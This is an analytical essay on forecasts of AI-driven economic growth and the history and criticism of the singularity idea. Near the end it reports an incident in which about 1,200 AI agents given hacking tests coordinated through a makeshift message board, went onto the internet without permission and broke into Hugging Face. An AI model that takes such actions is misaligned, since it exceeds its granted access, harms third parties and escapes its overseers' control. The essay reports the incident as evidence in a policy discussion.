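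Quiggin says that for decades the elasticity has been so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. In a talk in May 2026, Jones showed that computers have accounted for only a few percent of American output since 1985, because falling prices have cancelled out the enormous growth in their use. He takes this as evidence of weak links. In both accounts, computing has remained a small part of spending despite Moore's law, which Kurzweil expected to transform everything.

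Quiggin thinks that if superintelligent agents arrive, AI could grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it might transform fields such as programming and mathematics but change most others little, and most of the money invested in giant data centres would be lost. In late November he found the second outcome slightly more plausible, because a chart showed spending on AI tokens (the small units of text that models process and customers pay for) levelling off, though he added that nobody could tell for sure. Flat spending while prices fall means that customers are buying proportionally more tokens (an elasticity of about 1), not that demand is lacking. This is bad news for investors who expected revenue to soar, but customers are getting much more for their money.

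The past elasticity also reflects what computers could do at the time. A firm that already had enough spreadsheets had little reason to buy a thousand times as many when they got cheaper. But if an AI agent could do an employee's job, firms could pay for it with money they now spend on wages. About two thirds of American output goes to labour, so if firms spent a tenth of that on AI instead, computation's share of the economy would more than double.

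## Why economists and technologists forecast different growth

Growth models can produce anything from a small gain to infinite income, so a forecast depends mostly on its assumptions. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compiles 14 estimates of how much AI will add to growth. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), nearly all the economists in this compilation expect less than 3 percentage points a year, while people close to the AI industry expect up to 30.

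### Levels, additions and totals

Some estimates give a level, meaning how much larger AI will have made output or productivity by a certain date. Others give AI's addition to annual growth, or the total growth rate. The table combines some of Cunningham's entries with AI industry statements quoted in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026).

| Forecaster | Date | Figure | Period | Form |
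|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | 1.5 points a year (US labour productivity) | Ten years after wide adoption | Addition |
| Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh | March 2024 | 18% a year | If AI automates all work within 20 years | Total |
| Daron Acemoglu | April 2024 | 0.71% (US total factor productivity) | Ten years | Level |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel | June 2024 | 0.68 to 1.3 points a year (productivity) | Ten years | Addition |
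| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | 2024 | 30% a year "and beyond" | The following decade | Total |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | March 2025 | 30% a year (world output) | By 2035 | Total |
| International Monetary Fund | April 2025 | About 1% (European productivity) | Five years | Level |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | 1.5% (US output) | By 2035 | Level |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | February 2026 | 10 to 15% a year | – | Total |
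| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | August 2026 | "Economic doublings" | The 2030s | Total |

Acemoglu's 0.71 percent covers a decade, while Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is an annual rate, so their forecasts differ by much more than the roughly 25-fold gap between the numbers. Ten years at 18 percent would make the economy more than five times as large. Douglas's phrase is ambiguous. Moll and Imas take it to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but it could also mean two doublings over the decade, which would need only about 15 percent a year.

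The 14 estimates are not fully independent of one another. The European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund both used Acemoglu's method. The Bank for International Settlements calculated that output would be almost 30 percent higher after ten years, but it assumed an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year, partly because Goldman Sachs had forecast that much.

The two camps also overlap. Korinek is an economist, and his 18 percent figure describes a scenario in which AI automates everything. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE model, has written that he doesn't expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas charted AI raising growth from 1.9 to 2.1 percent a year, but Moneywise notes that the bank also included paths for an "upside singularity" and a "downside singularity".

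### How Acemoglu reached less than 1 percent

Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, relied on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when one activity gets cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the percentage saving multiplied by that activity's share of output. For example, if AI cuts the cost of some work by 10 percent, and that work makes up 5 percent of the economy, productivity rises by 0.5 percent.

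He assumed that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He then multiplied this by the labour cost saved on each task and by labour's share of output. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with different inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs.

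| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of output | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

(The draft that Cunningham quotes has 0.71 percent instead of 0.66.) No input differs by more than a factor of three, but together the inputs produce a tenfold difference. Acemoglu thought his own result might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. He lowered the gain to less than 0.53 percent to allow for harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context.

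Several of his inputs are now out of date. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to the cost of using language models. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that low estimates consider only models like GPT-4 and not their successors. Agents in 2026 could already complete some tasks that take a person hours.

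Better inputs would raise Acemoglu's estimate, but his formula could not produce explosive growth. Even if firms used AI for every task in the economy and saved 27 percent of the labour cost each time, the gain would be about 14 percent over ten years, or 1.4 percent a year. The formula adds up the savings on a fixed list of tasks. It leaves out new products, extra machines bought with the higher output, and faster research, which drive explosive growth in other models. The method is reasonable for estimating what a particular set of tools will save, but it can't test whether AI will cause explosive growth.

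*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, shows how much the result can change with the inputs. Co-author Charles Jones's work on weak links suggests that explosive growth would be slow to arrive. The third column is the share of all work done with AI, calculated by multiplying the first two inputs.

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks affected × share of each done with AI | Work done with AI | Output, compared with no AI |
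|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% × 20% | 4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 30% × 40% | 12% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 50% × 60% | 30% | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the 15 percent figure is not a forecast by Anthropic's economists.

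Acemoglu returned to the subject in early October 2026, when he posted a daily question about AI on Twitter. The economist Joshua Gans replied to each and collected the questions and replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026). Acemoglu accepted that AI models have impressive capabilities and that the technology could be transformative. But he suspected that AI companies were building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. In his view, training optimizes models for measures that nobody can fully specify, so they malfunction more as people demand more of them. He wanted to keep AI within safe domains and give democratic institutions a say in its direction.

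Gans replied that a system could be both superintelligent and distorted, which is what AI safety researchers have long worried about. He objected that confining AI would stop people from experimenting with it, and argued that society could manage AI's faults as they appeared, much as it manages people's.

Gans is right that unreliability doesn't rule out great ability. But Acemoglu's suspicion, if correct, would support his low growth estimate, because firms can't hand difficult work to a system that fails unpredictably. His remedy would also slow growth by limiting where firms could use AI. A low forecast can therefore reflect a policy the forecaster expects or recommends, as well as a judgement about the technology.

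### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas are harder for technologists to dismiss, because they agree that AI's capabilities are exploding. They deny only that this will soon raise economic growth above 10 percent a year. Their argument is about an economic singularity and leaves open whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

They recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent. The table applies the same calculation to some of the other forecasts.

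| Annual growth | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Growth would also take time to rise. If it stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling within 15 years would require 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten. This calculation is a useful check on careless forecasts, but a high required rate does not prove a forecast wrong, since someone in 1750 would have found today's incomes just as hard to believe.

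Moll and Imas agree that a textbook model can easily produce explosive growth. They argue that it would take five things in practice, all at once:

1. Firms automate work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, rather than on scarce physical goods, messy jobs and services they want from a person.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
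4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

Growth in total output is an average of growth across industries, weighted by each industry's share of spending. If half of spending goes to automated industries growing by 30 percent a year and half to industries growing by 2 percent, total growth is 16 percent. If the automated goods then become so cheap that they take only a tenth of spending, total growth falls to 4.8 percent, even though the automated industries are still growing by 30 percent.

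That is close to the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they say their baseline is not a forecast and the uncertainty is enormous. It is also well above most of the economists' estimates in Cunningham's compilation, since it would more than double current US growth.

Their first two conditions are persuasive, but the one about research is too strict. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent even though faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. Rapid automation of existing work is enough for a few years of double-digit growth. Sustaining that growth would be much harder, because firms can automate a task only once.

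When one condition holds, the others also tend to be more likely to hold. If each had an independent 70 percent chance, all five would hold 17 percent of the time. But AI good enough to automate most office work would probably be good at research too, so multiplying the chances as if they were independent underestimates the chance of explosive growth.

Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has changed work dramatically, to the rest of the economy. That may well be true, but it doesn't show the insiders are wrong, since economists could equally be extrapolating from 150 years of 2 percent growth.

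Moll bet on his view in August 2026, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that US output per person will rise by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and AI systems aren't counted in the population. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sided with Moll but described the disagreement as genuine.

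At odds of four to one, the bet is worth taking for someone who puts the chance of such growth above 20 percent, and worth opposing for someone who puts it lower. The bet would settle only part of the dispute. Moll would still win if growth reached 12 percent in one year, even though his article with Imas calls growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely. He would also win if growth did not reach 20 percent until 2036, even though the technologists' forecast would have been only a few years too early.

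### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy and a 2023 paper by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu both define explosive growth as 30 percent a year, about ten times the historical rate, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years.

Erdil and Besiroglu's argument starts from the fact that companies can add AI systems faster than a country can add people. Suppose a country has 160 million workers and AI equivalent to another 10 million, and the AI workforce triples every year. In the table, output varies with labour raised to the power of two thirds, while technology and other capital stay the same.

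| Year | Human workers | AI workers | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 million | 10 million | – |
| 1 | 160 million | 30 million | 8% |
| 2 | 160 million | 90 million | 20% |
| 3 | 160 million | 270 million | 44% |

AI hardly affects growth while it is a small part of the workforce, then comes to dominate growth within a few years. Normal growth today is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay normal.

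The calculation assumes that AI can do any job a person can. Moll and Imas argue that AI is different from a million new workers, and that if it could do only some jobs, the jobs it couldn't do would limit output. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was not yet justified.

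They also argue that rapid automation can speed up growth before machines do everything. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The result surprised the modellers. It is fairly close to the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which AI also does about 30 percent of work and growth reaches 15 percent.

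Two quite different models therefore give broadly similar answers for the same amount of automation if it happens quickly. In the extreme scenario, output is 32 percent higher after six years, which adds an average of about 4.7 points to annual growth. Spread over twenty years, the same gain would add only 1.4 points a year, about as much as Goldman Sachs forecast. Much of the gap between economists' and technologists' forecasts comes from whether they expect firms to take six years or twenty to hand that work to AI.

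In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu's opponent argued that a growth model becomes less reliable the further people take it from the conditions it was designed to explain. Besiroglu replied that growth had accelerated sharply before, with the rise of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and that countries catching up with richer ones had grown at double-digit rates. But those countries could buy machines and copy methods that already existed elsewhere. Their record shows that people can build factories and roads fast enough for 10 percent growth, but not that inventors can supply new technology at that pace.

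### Tournaments and surveys

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to try to get the two sides to agree (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. Participants shared their reasoning, and the institute rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a reason to understand that group's arguments.

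The median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. The median AI expert's estimate stayed at 25 percent, so the gap grew from fivefold to tenfold.

The institute then asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to spend 20 to 80 hours each over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either. The Asterisk essay, whose author is sceptical of explosive growth, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak. Economic models give explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so people fall back on the beliefs they started with.

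That is a fair account of 2022, but the evidence about AI has changed since. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. That record should count against their scepticism about the technology, though it doesn't test their views on how technology affects growth.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed 69 economists, along with employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. In its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress by 2030. The full paper, of the same title, reports that the median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5 percent, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

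"Every group" includes the employees of AI companies. The forecasts of 10 to 30 percent growth come from some prominent people in the industry, but the median employee in the survey gave a forecast much closer to the economists'.

The survey also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the median answers.

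| Growth if AI progress is rapid | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% |

O'Neill and colleagues say the disagreement over growth arises largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. That can't be the whole explanation, because economists who imagined AI better than people at most tasks still expected growth slower than the roughly 4 percent of the postwar boom. They cited long delays between earlier inventions and measured productivity gains, and the institute's analysts added limits on energy and chips, trade conflict and an ageing population, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

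Those are good reasons for slow growth by 2030 but weaker ones for 3.5 percent growth in 2050, by which time firms would have had decades to adapt to machines that outperformed their staff. The economists may have had weak links in mind, or they may not have taken the scenario literally.

The public is more optimistic. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it, then put the median answers into their model. Projected output in 2030 was about 8 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario.

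### Interest rates, share prices and investment

Financial markets offer another test, because investors lose money if they are wrong. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up interest rates. A standard formula for the long-run interest rate after inflation is

r = ρ + γg

where g is the expected growth of people's consumption, ρ (rho) measures their impatience, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 15 percent implies 16 percent. Long-term rates in 2026 were nowhere near that. Economists did not expect AI to move them much soon, either. In a poll of 45 economists in early 2026, almost 60 percent thought AI would lower the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates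 nor slows the economy, by less than 0.2 points over two years, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't expect an imminent boom that makes nearly everyone richer, but weaker evidence against a boom whose gains go to a few owners of AI companies. This is because workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI have a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down.

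High AI share prices are similarly ambiguous, because they don't have to mean that investors expect broad prosperity. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models an economy in which a singularity raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving that household 25 percent poorer (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Shares in AI companies do well in that event, so people buy them as insurance. With a 1 percent chance of a singularity in each period, AI shares cost roughly twice as much, relative to their dividends, as other shares. Chen's numbers are illustrative, and AI agents wrote most of the paper.

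AI companies' investment plans imply more growth than interest rates do. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a moderate scenario in which those plans make sense only if a boom adds about 5 percentage points to growth. The calculation depends on strong assumptions about market power and the cost of expanding quickly. It also isn't independent evidence, because the people who approve the spending often make the forecasts too.

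The spending itself already affects growth. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to run a simulation and found that building data centres had raised the level of US output by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. Higher share prices, which encourage people to spend, bring the total to about 0.6 percent. He warned that much of this gain could disappear if share prices fell. He thought AI was also beginning to raise productivity slightly, and Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also found only small effects so far.

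Some forecasts will be testable soon. In September 2026 Elon Musk guessed that AI would roughly double US growth in 2027, from about 2 to about 4 percent (24/7 Wall St., *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%*, 2026). The labour economist Gad Levanon expects growth to average 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession (EconoTimes, *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook*, 2026). If growth reaches 4 percent in 2027, economists will need to check how much came from construction and rising share prices. Only the part that came from higher productivity would support the technologists' argument.

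## How the singularity idea spread and what critics say it does

Several people who now lead AI companies encountered the idea of a singularity long before anyone had data on AI speeding up research. The idea is older than computers. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace one version to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The movement around the idea was started later by people who met on an email list.

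### From an email list to AI companies

In 1988 Max More and Tom Bell started *Extropy*, a magazine for people who wanted technology to remove the limits on human life and intelligence. From 1991 these "Extropians" argued on an email list that Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom later joined. Vinge's fiction gave them a picture of the singularity. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people who have skipped forward in time find the Earth empty and suspect that humanity has passed through one. An Extropian coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity, but the word later came to mean someone who works to bring it about.

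Yudkowsky was that kind of singularitarian in 2000, when he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, hoping to build a superintelligence quickly. Within eight months he had begun to doubt that a very intelligent machine would automatically be kind, and he started working on how to make it kind. The institute relied on private donations, including large ones from the investor Peter Thiel, who also helped pay for its Singularity Summits. The first took place at Stanford in 2006, the year after Smart's foundation held its last conference there, and the institute held one every year until 2012.

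The Summits brought believers together with investors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit, met Thiel at around the same time, and soon secured investment from his fund for DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky has spent most of his career warning that such companies could kill everyone.

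Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns reached a different audience through Singularity University, which he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California. Students paid $25,000 for a nine-week summer course on fast-improving technologies. In 2012 the Singularity Institute, whose members were the people most worried about an intelligence explosion, sold its name and the Summit to the university. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute soon afterwards.

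Whether Good's argument is sound does not depend on whether anyone acted on it. But people who believed in an intelligence explosion helped to finance the machines that might cause one, so their belief has probably affected when those machines will arrive.

### What insiders mean by the word now

Altman used the word again in June 2025, in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, telling an audience of economists, bankers and officials that "the singularity is here." He published the speech in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

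Less than three weeks earlier, 22 authors had published a warning to governments, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark.

| | Altman | Clark | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Singularity | Singularity | Intelligence explosion |
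| Meaning | Smooth exponential progress that looks steep ahead and flat behind | AI speeds up all of science until people struggle to keep up | Automated AI research fits years of AI progress into months or less |
| Has it begun? | Yes | Yes | No, and it may never begin |
| Main requests | Solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available | Strict international rules, openness about safety, investment in infrastructure | Reporting by companies, outside auditors, ways to limit the pace, emergency plans |

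Although Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon", his meaning is close to Kurzweil's accelerating change. Anyone who held the strong event horizon view would have stopped forecasting at that point, but Altman went on to predict that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and he was right. He also thought that robots that do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He asked for an early public conversation about the limits society should set, but proposed no particular law.

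Clark borrowed his definition from Vinge's 1993 essay but applied a weaker standard. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, whereas Clark's evidence is that AI has begun to work at the frontier of science. His examples include solutions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI operates remotely. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

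These examples show that AI contributes to science, but not that science as a whole has sped up, as Clark's definition requires. He gave no measure of its overall pace. A tenfold increase in code also doesn't imply an equal increase in the rate of progress, since METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Clark also cited a score of roughly 94 percent on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) points out that the score covers a revised set of 295 problems and leaves out the separate top tier.

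Clark also said that AI could raise US output to $44 trillion by 2030, from a little over $30 trillion now, according to *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a report by the Chinese news service 财联社. That would take growth of about 10 percent a year. The figure comes from an internal Anthropic model, holds only under certain conditions, and is close to the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, who did not assign that scenario a probability.

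Chan and colleagues write, more cautiously, that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but is probably approaching it. They calculate from existing estimates that if AI did all the research and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. They also list what could prevent this: ideas that get harder to find, too few chips or data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months.

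Clark signed that paper and announced the singularity 19 days later without contradicting himself, because the two statements are about different things. He thinks that accelerating change has arrived and that an intelligence explosion might happen. A listener who knew only the word "singularity" could easily have thought he meant that both had begun.

The requests differ as much as the definitions. Kurtenbach's (2026) *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* reports that Clark, on a panel the day before his lecture, said it "cannot only be companies making" decisions about AI. In Bhatt's *Bangkok*, an interview for the IMF's magazine, he said that companies should have to disclose how they test their systems and keep them from being stolen or escaping. Chan and colleagues would let governments go further, for example by capping how much capability may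 rise in a given period.

### Religious hopes

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Believers feel out of place in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and hope for new bodies in it. In the modern version, people copy their minds into machines. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod made the same comparison when he called the singularity "the rapture for nerds".

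Kurzweil's own remarks make the comparison easy. Fisher and Severini note that he has called the Singularity our "destiny", and he answered "Not yet" when a documentary-maker asked him whether God exists.

A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. A nuclear war would resemble Armageddon, but it could still happen. Chalmers's version of the argument for an intelligence explosion contains no hope of salvation, and anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

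Geraci's criticism could still explain a bias in the forecasts. If people wanted the singularity to rescue them from death, they would tend to choose dates within their own lifetimes. Kevin Kelly named this tendency the Maes-Garreau law. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for it in a collection of dated AI predictions and found no sign of it. Kurzweil may still be an example, since he will turn 97 in 2045 and expects medicine to keep him alive until then. That expectation is a reason to distrust his dates for biology, where his record is already poor, but it has no bearing on how fast AI improves.

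### A future that nobody can stop

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, focus more on how certain people are about a transformed future than on why they believe in it. They distinguish people who think AI will probably transform society from those who think it must. They put Altman in the second group because he called technological progress "unstoppable" in 2021. Clark titled a lecture at Oxford *Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not* (HAI Lab, 2026).

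Certainty that superintelligence is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. If every company believes that somebody will build it, each has a reason to build it first, and the race then looks like proof that nobody could have stopped it. In 1993, Vinge had already named the desire for competitive advantage as a cause of the singularity.

Fisher and Severini also suspect that the belief gained authority from surveys of experts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on such polls instead. But one of the polls had a response rate of only 31 percent, and about 68 percent of its respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. The polls may therefore have partly measured how far singularitarian ideas had spread.

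But many believers make a conditional claim. Chalmers's premises all hold only "absent defeaters", and he counts a ban as a defeater. Chan and colleagues ask governments to prepare ways to slow automated research, which would be pointless if nothing could slow it. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026. A pause at one company doesn't prove that all of them could stop together, since its rivals can use the time to catch up. But the argument that "someone else will build it anyway" supports an agreement between companies or countries at least as much as it supports a race.

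Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that the fundamental questions in this debate, including whether technology will keep accelerating, cannot be scientifically proven. Cunningham and colleagues have proposed a way to measure whether AI research sustains its own acceleration. The answer would settle a large part of what the two sides disagree about now, though not how technology will develop in the long run.

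### Who profits

Anthropic was preparing to go public when Clark gave his lecture, and did so a month later. Recent reports had put its expected valuation at about $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion, according to 财联社. Investors who think the singularity has begun will presumably pay more for a company at the centre of it.

In a passage that Fisher and Severini quote, the investor Marc Andreessen accuses company heads of warning of disaster because they want regulation that would protect them from new competitors. Andreessen has an interest too, since he invests in AI companies that regulation might slow down.

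The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* concedes that readers should treat insiders' predictions skeptically, but adds that Hinton and Bengio also expect superintelligence in as little as five years. Hinton left Google in 2023 and Bengio runs a nonprofit, so neither speaks for a company that sells AI, although Hinton has invested in one, Cohere. Their agreement is a good reply to the claim that only people selling AI believe in an intelligence explosion, but both scientists could be wrong.

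Some of what Clark says is hard to explain as salesmanship. He told Bhatt that if he were the finance minister of a low-income country, he wouldn't spend money on data centres or expensive power plants. His request for compulsory transparency is more ambiguous, because a large company can afford to comply more easily than a small one. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except the one it favours.

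A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to exaggerate, though it may still be true. If a company's founder would announce a singularity whether or not one had begun, investors learn nothing from the announcement. They would learn more from measurements by outsiders such as METR, though even METR depended on the company for its data.

### Harm to people now

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most hostile case in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics and set off the race to build AGI. They also say that talk of utopia and extinction draws attention away from people AI companies already harm,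 such as badly paid data workers, artists whose work the companies take, and victims of biased software.

Transhumanism has some historical links to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on Huxley's beliefs, and many people who fear such an explosion reject the goal of improving the human race.

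Gebru and Torres also make an engineering objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Engineers can test a tool against its stated purpose, but nobody can fully test a system that is supposed to do everything. This objection still holds up, but it is a reason to think that AGI would be unsafe, not that companies can't build it.

Researchers have tested the charge that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This answers the charge for public opinion, but not for legislators, who have a limited number of days in session, or for foundations, which must choose which research to fund.

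Both subjects came up at the IMF, at least. Kurtenbach reports that the fund's head, Kristalina Georgieva, spoke on Clark's panel about young people who would once have taken routine professional jobs and now serve coffee. Chan and colleagues suggest compulsory reports on safety testing, which could help with both present and future harms. They also suggest sealing off a laboratory's network, but that would not help a call-centre worker who has lost a job.

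### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

Noah Smith accepts that the dangers of AI deserve discussion. But in November 2026 he complained that almost every conversation about AI safety he heard in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He suggested that this might be the wrong frame, because even if AI only improves at a steady pace, it will still acquire many of the abilities that people fear.

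A 2026 incident that Chan and colleagues describe already provides some evidence for this view. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately, but the agents built a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened without an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect very rapid technological development even if AI never improves itself, companies stop adding computing power and algorithms improve more slowly.

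The best reply is that speed determines how long people have to respond. Suppose a danger appears once AI is 1,000 times as capable as today by some measure. If capability doubles every six months, the danger arrives in about five years. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, it arrives in about 27 months, and the last doubling takes less than four weeks. A government that needs three years to pass a law and staff a regulator would be ready at the steady pace but too late at the accelerating one.

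Some defences also can't speed up as much as the threats. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and inject it into one person at a time. In computer security the gap may be smaller, because AI can help repair software as well as attack it.

In an intelligence explosion, unlike in steady progress, people would also do less and less of the research, so they would have fewer chances to notice a fault before one generation of AI passed it on to the next. That could happen even at a moderate speed, which suggests tracking how much of the work people still check, as well as how fast the models improve.

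Smith's question matters most for choosing between policies. Incident reports and better defences against cyberattacks are worthwhile at almost any speed of progress. The power to shut down automated research, or a legal limit on how fast capability may grow, is much harder to justify if progress will be steady, because either could delay useful technology and give governments a power they might abuse. People who want those measures still need to show that an intelligence explosion is likely enough to justify these risks.
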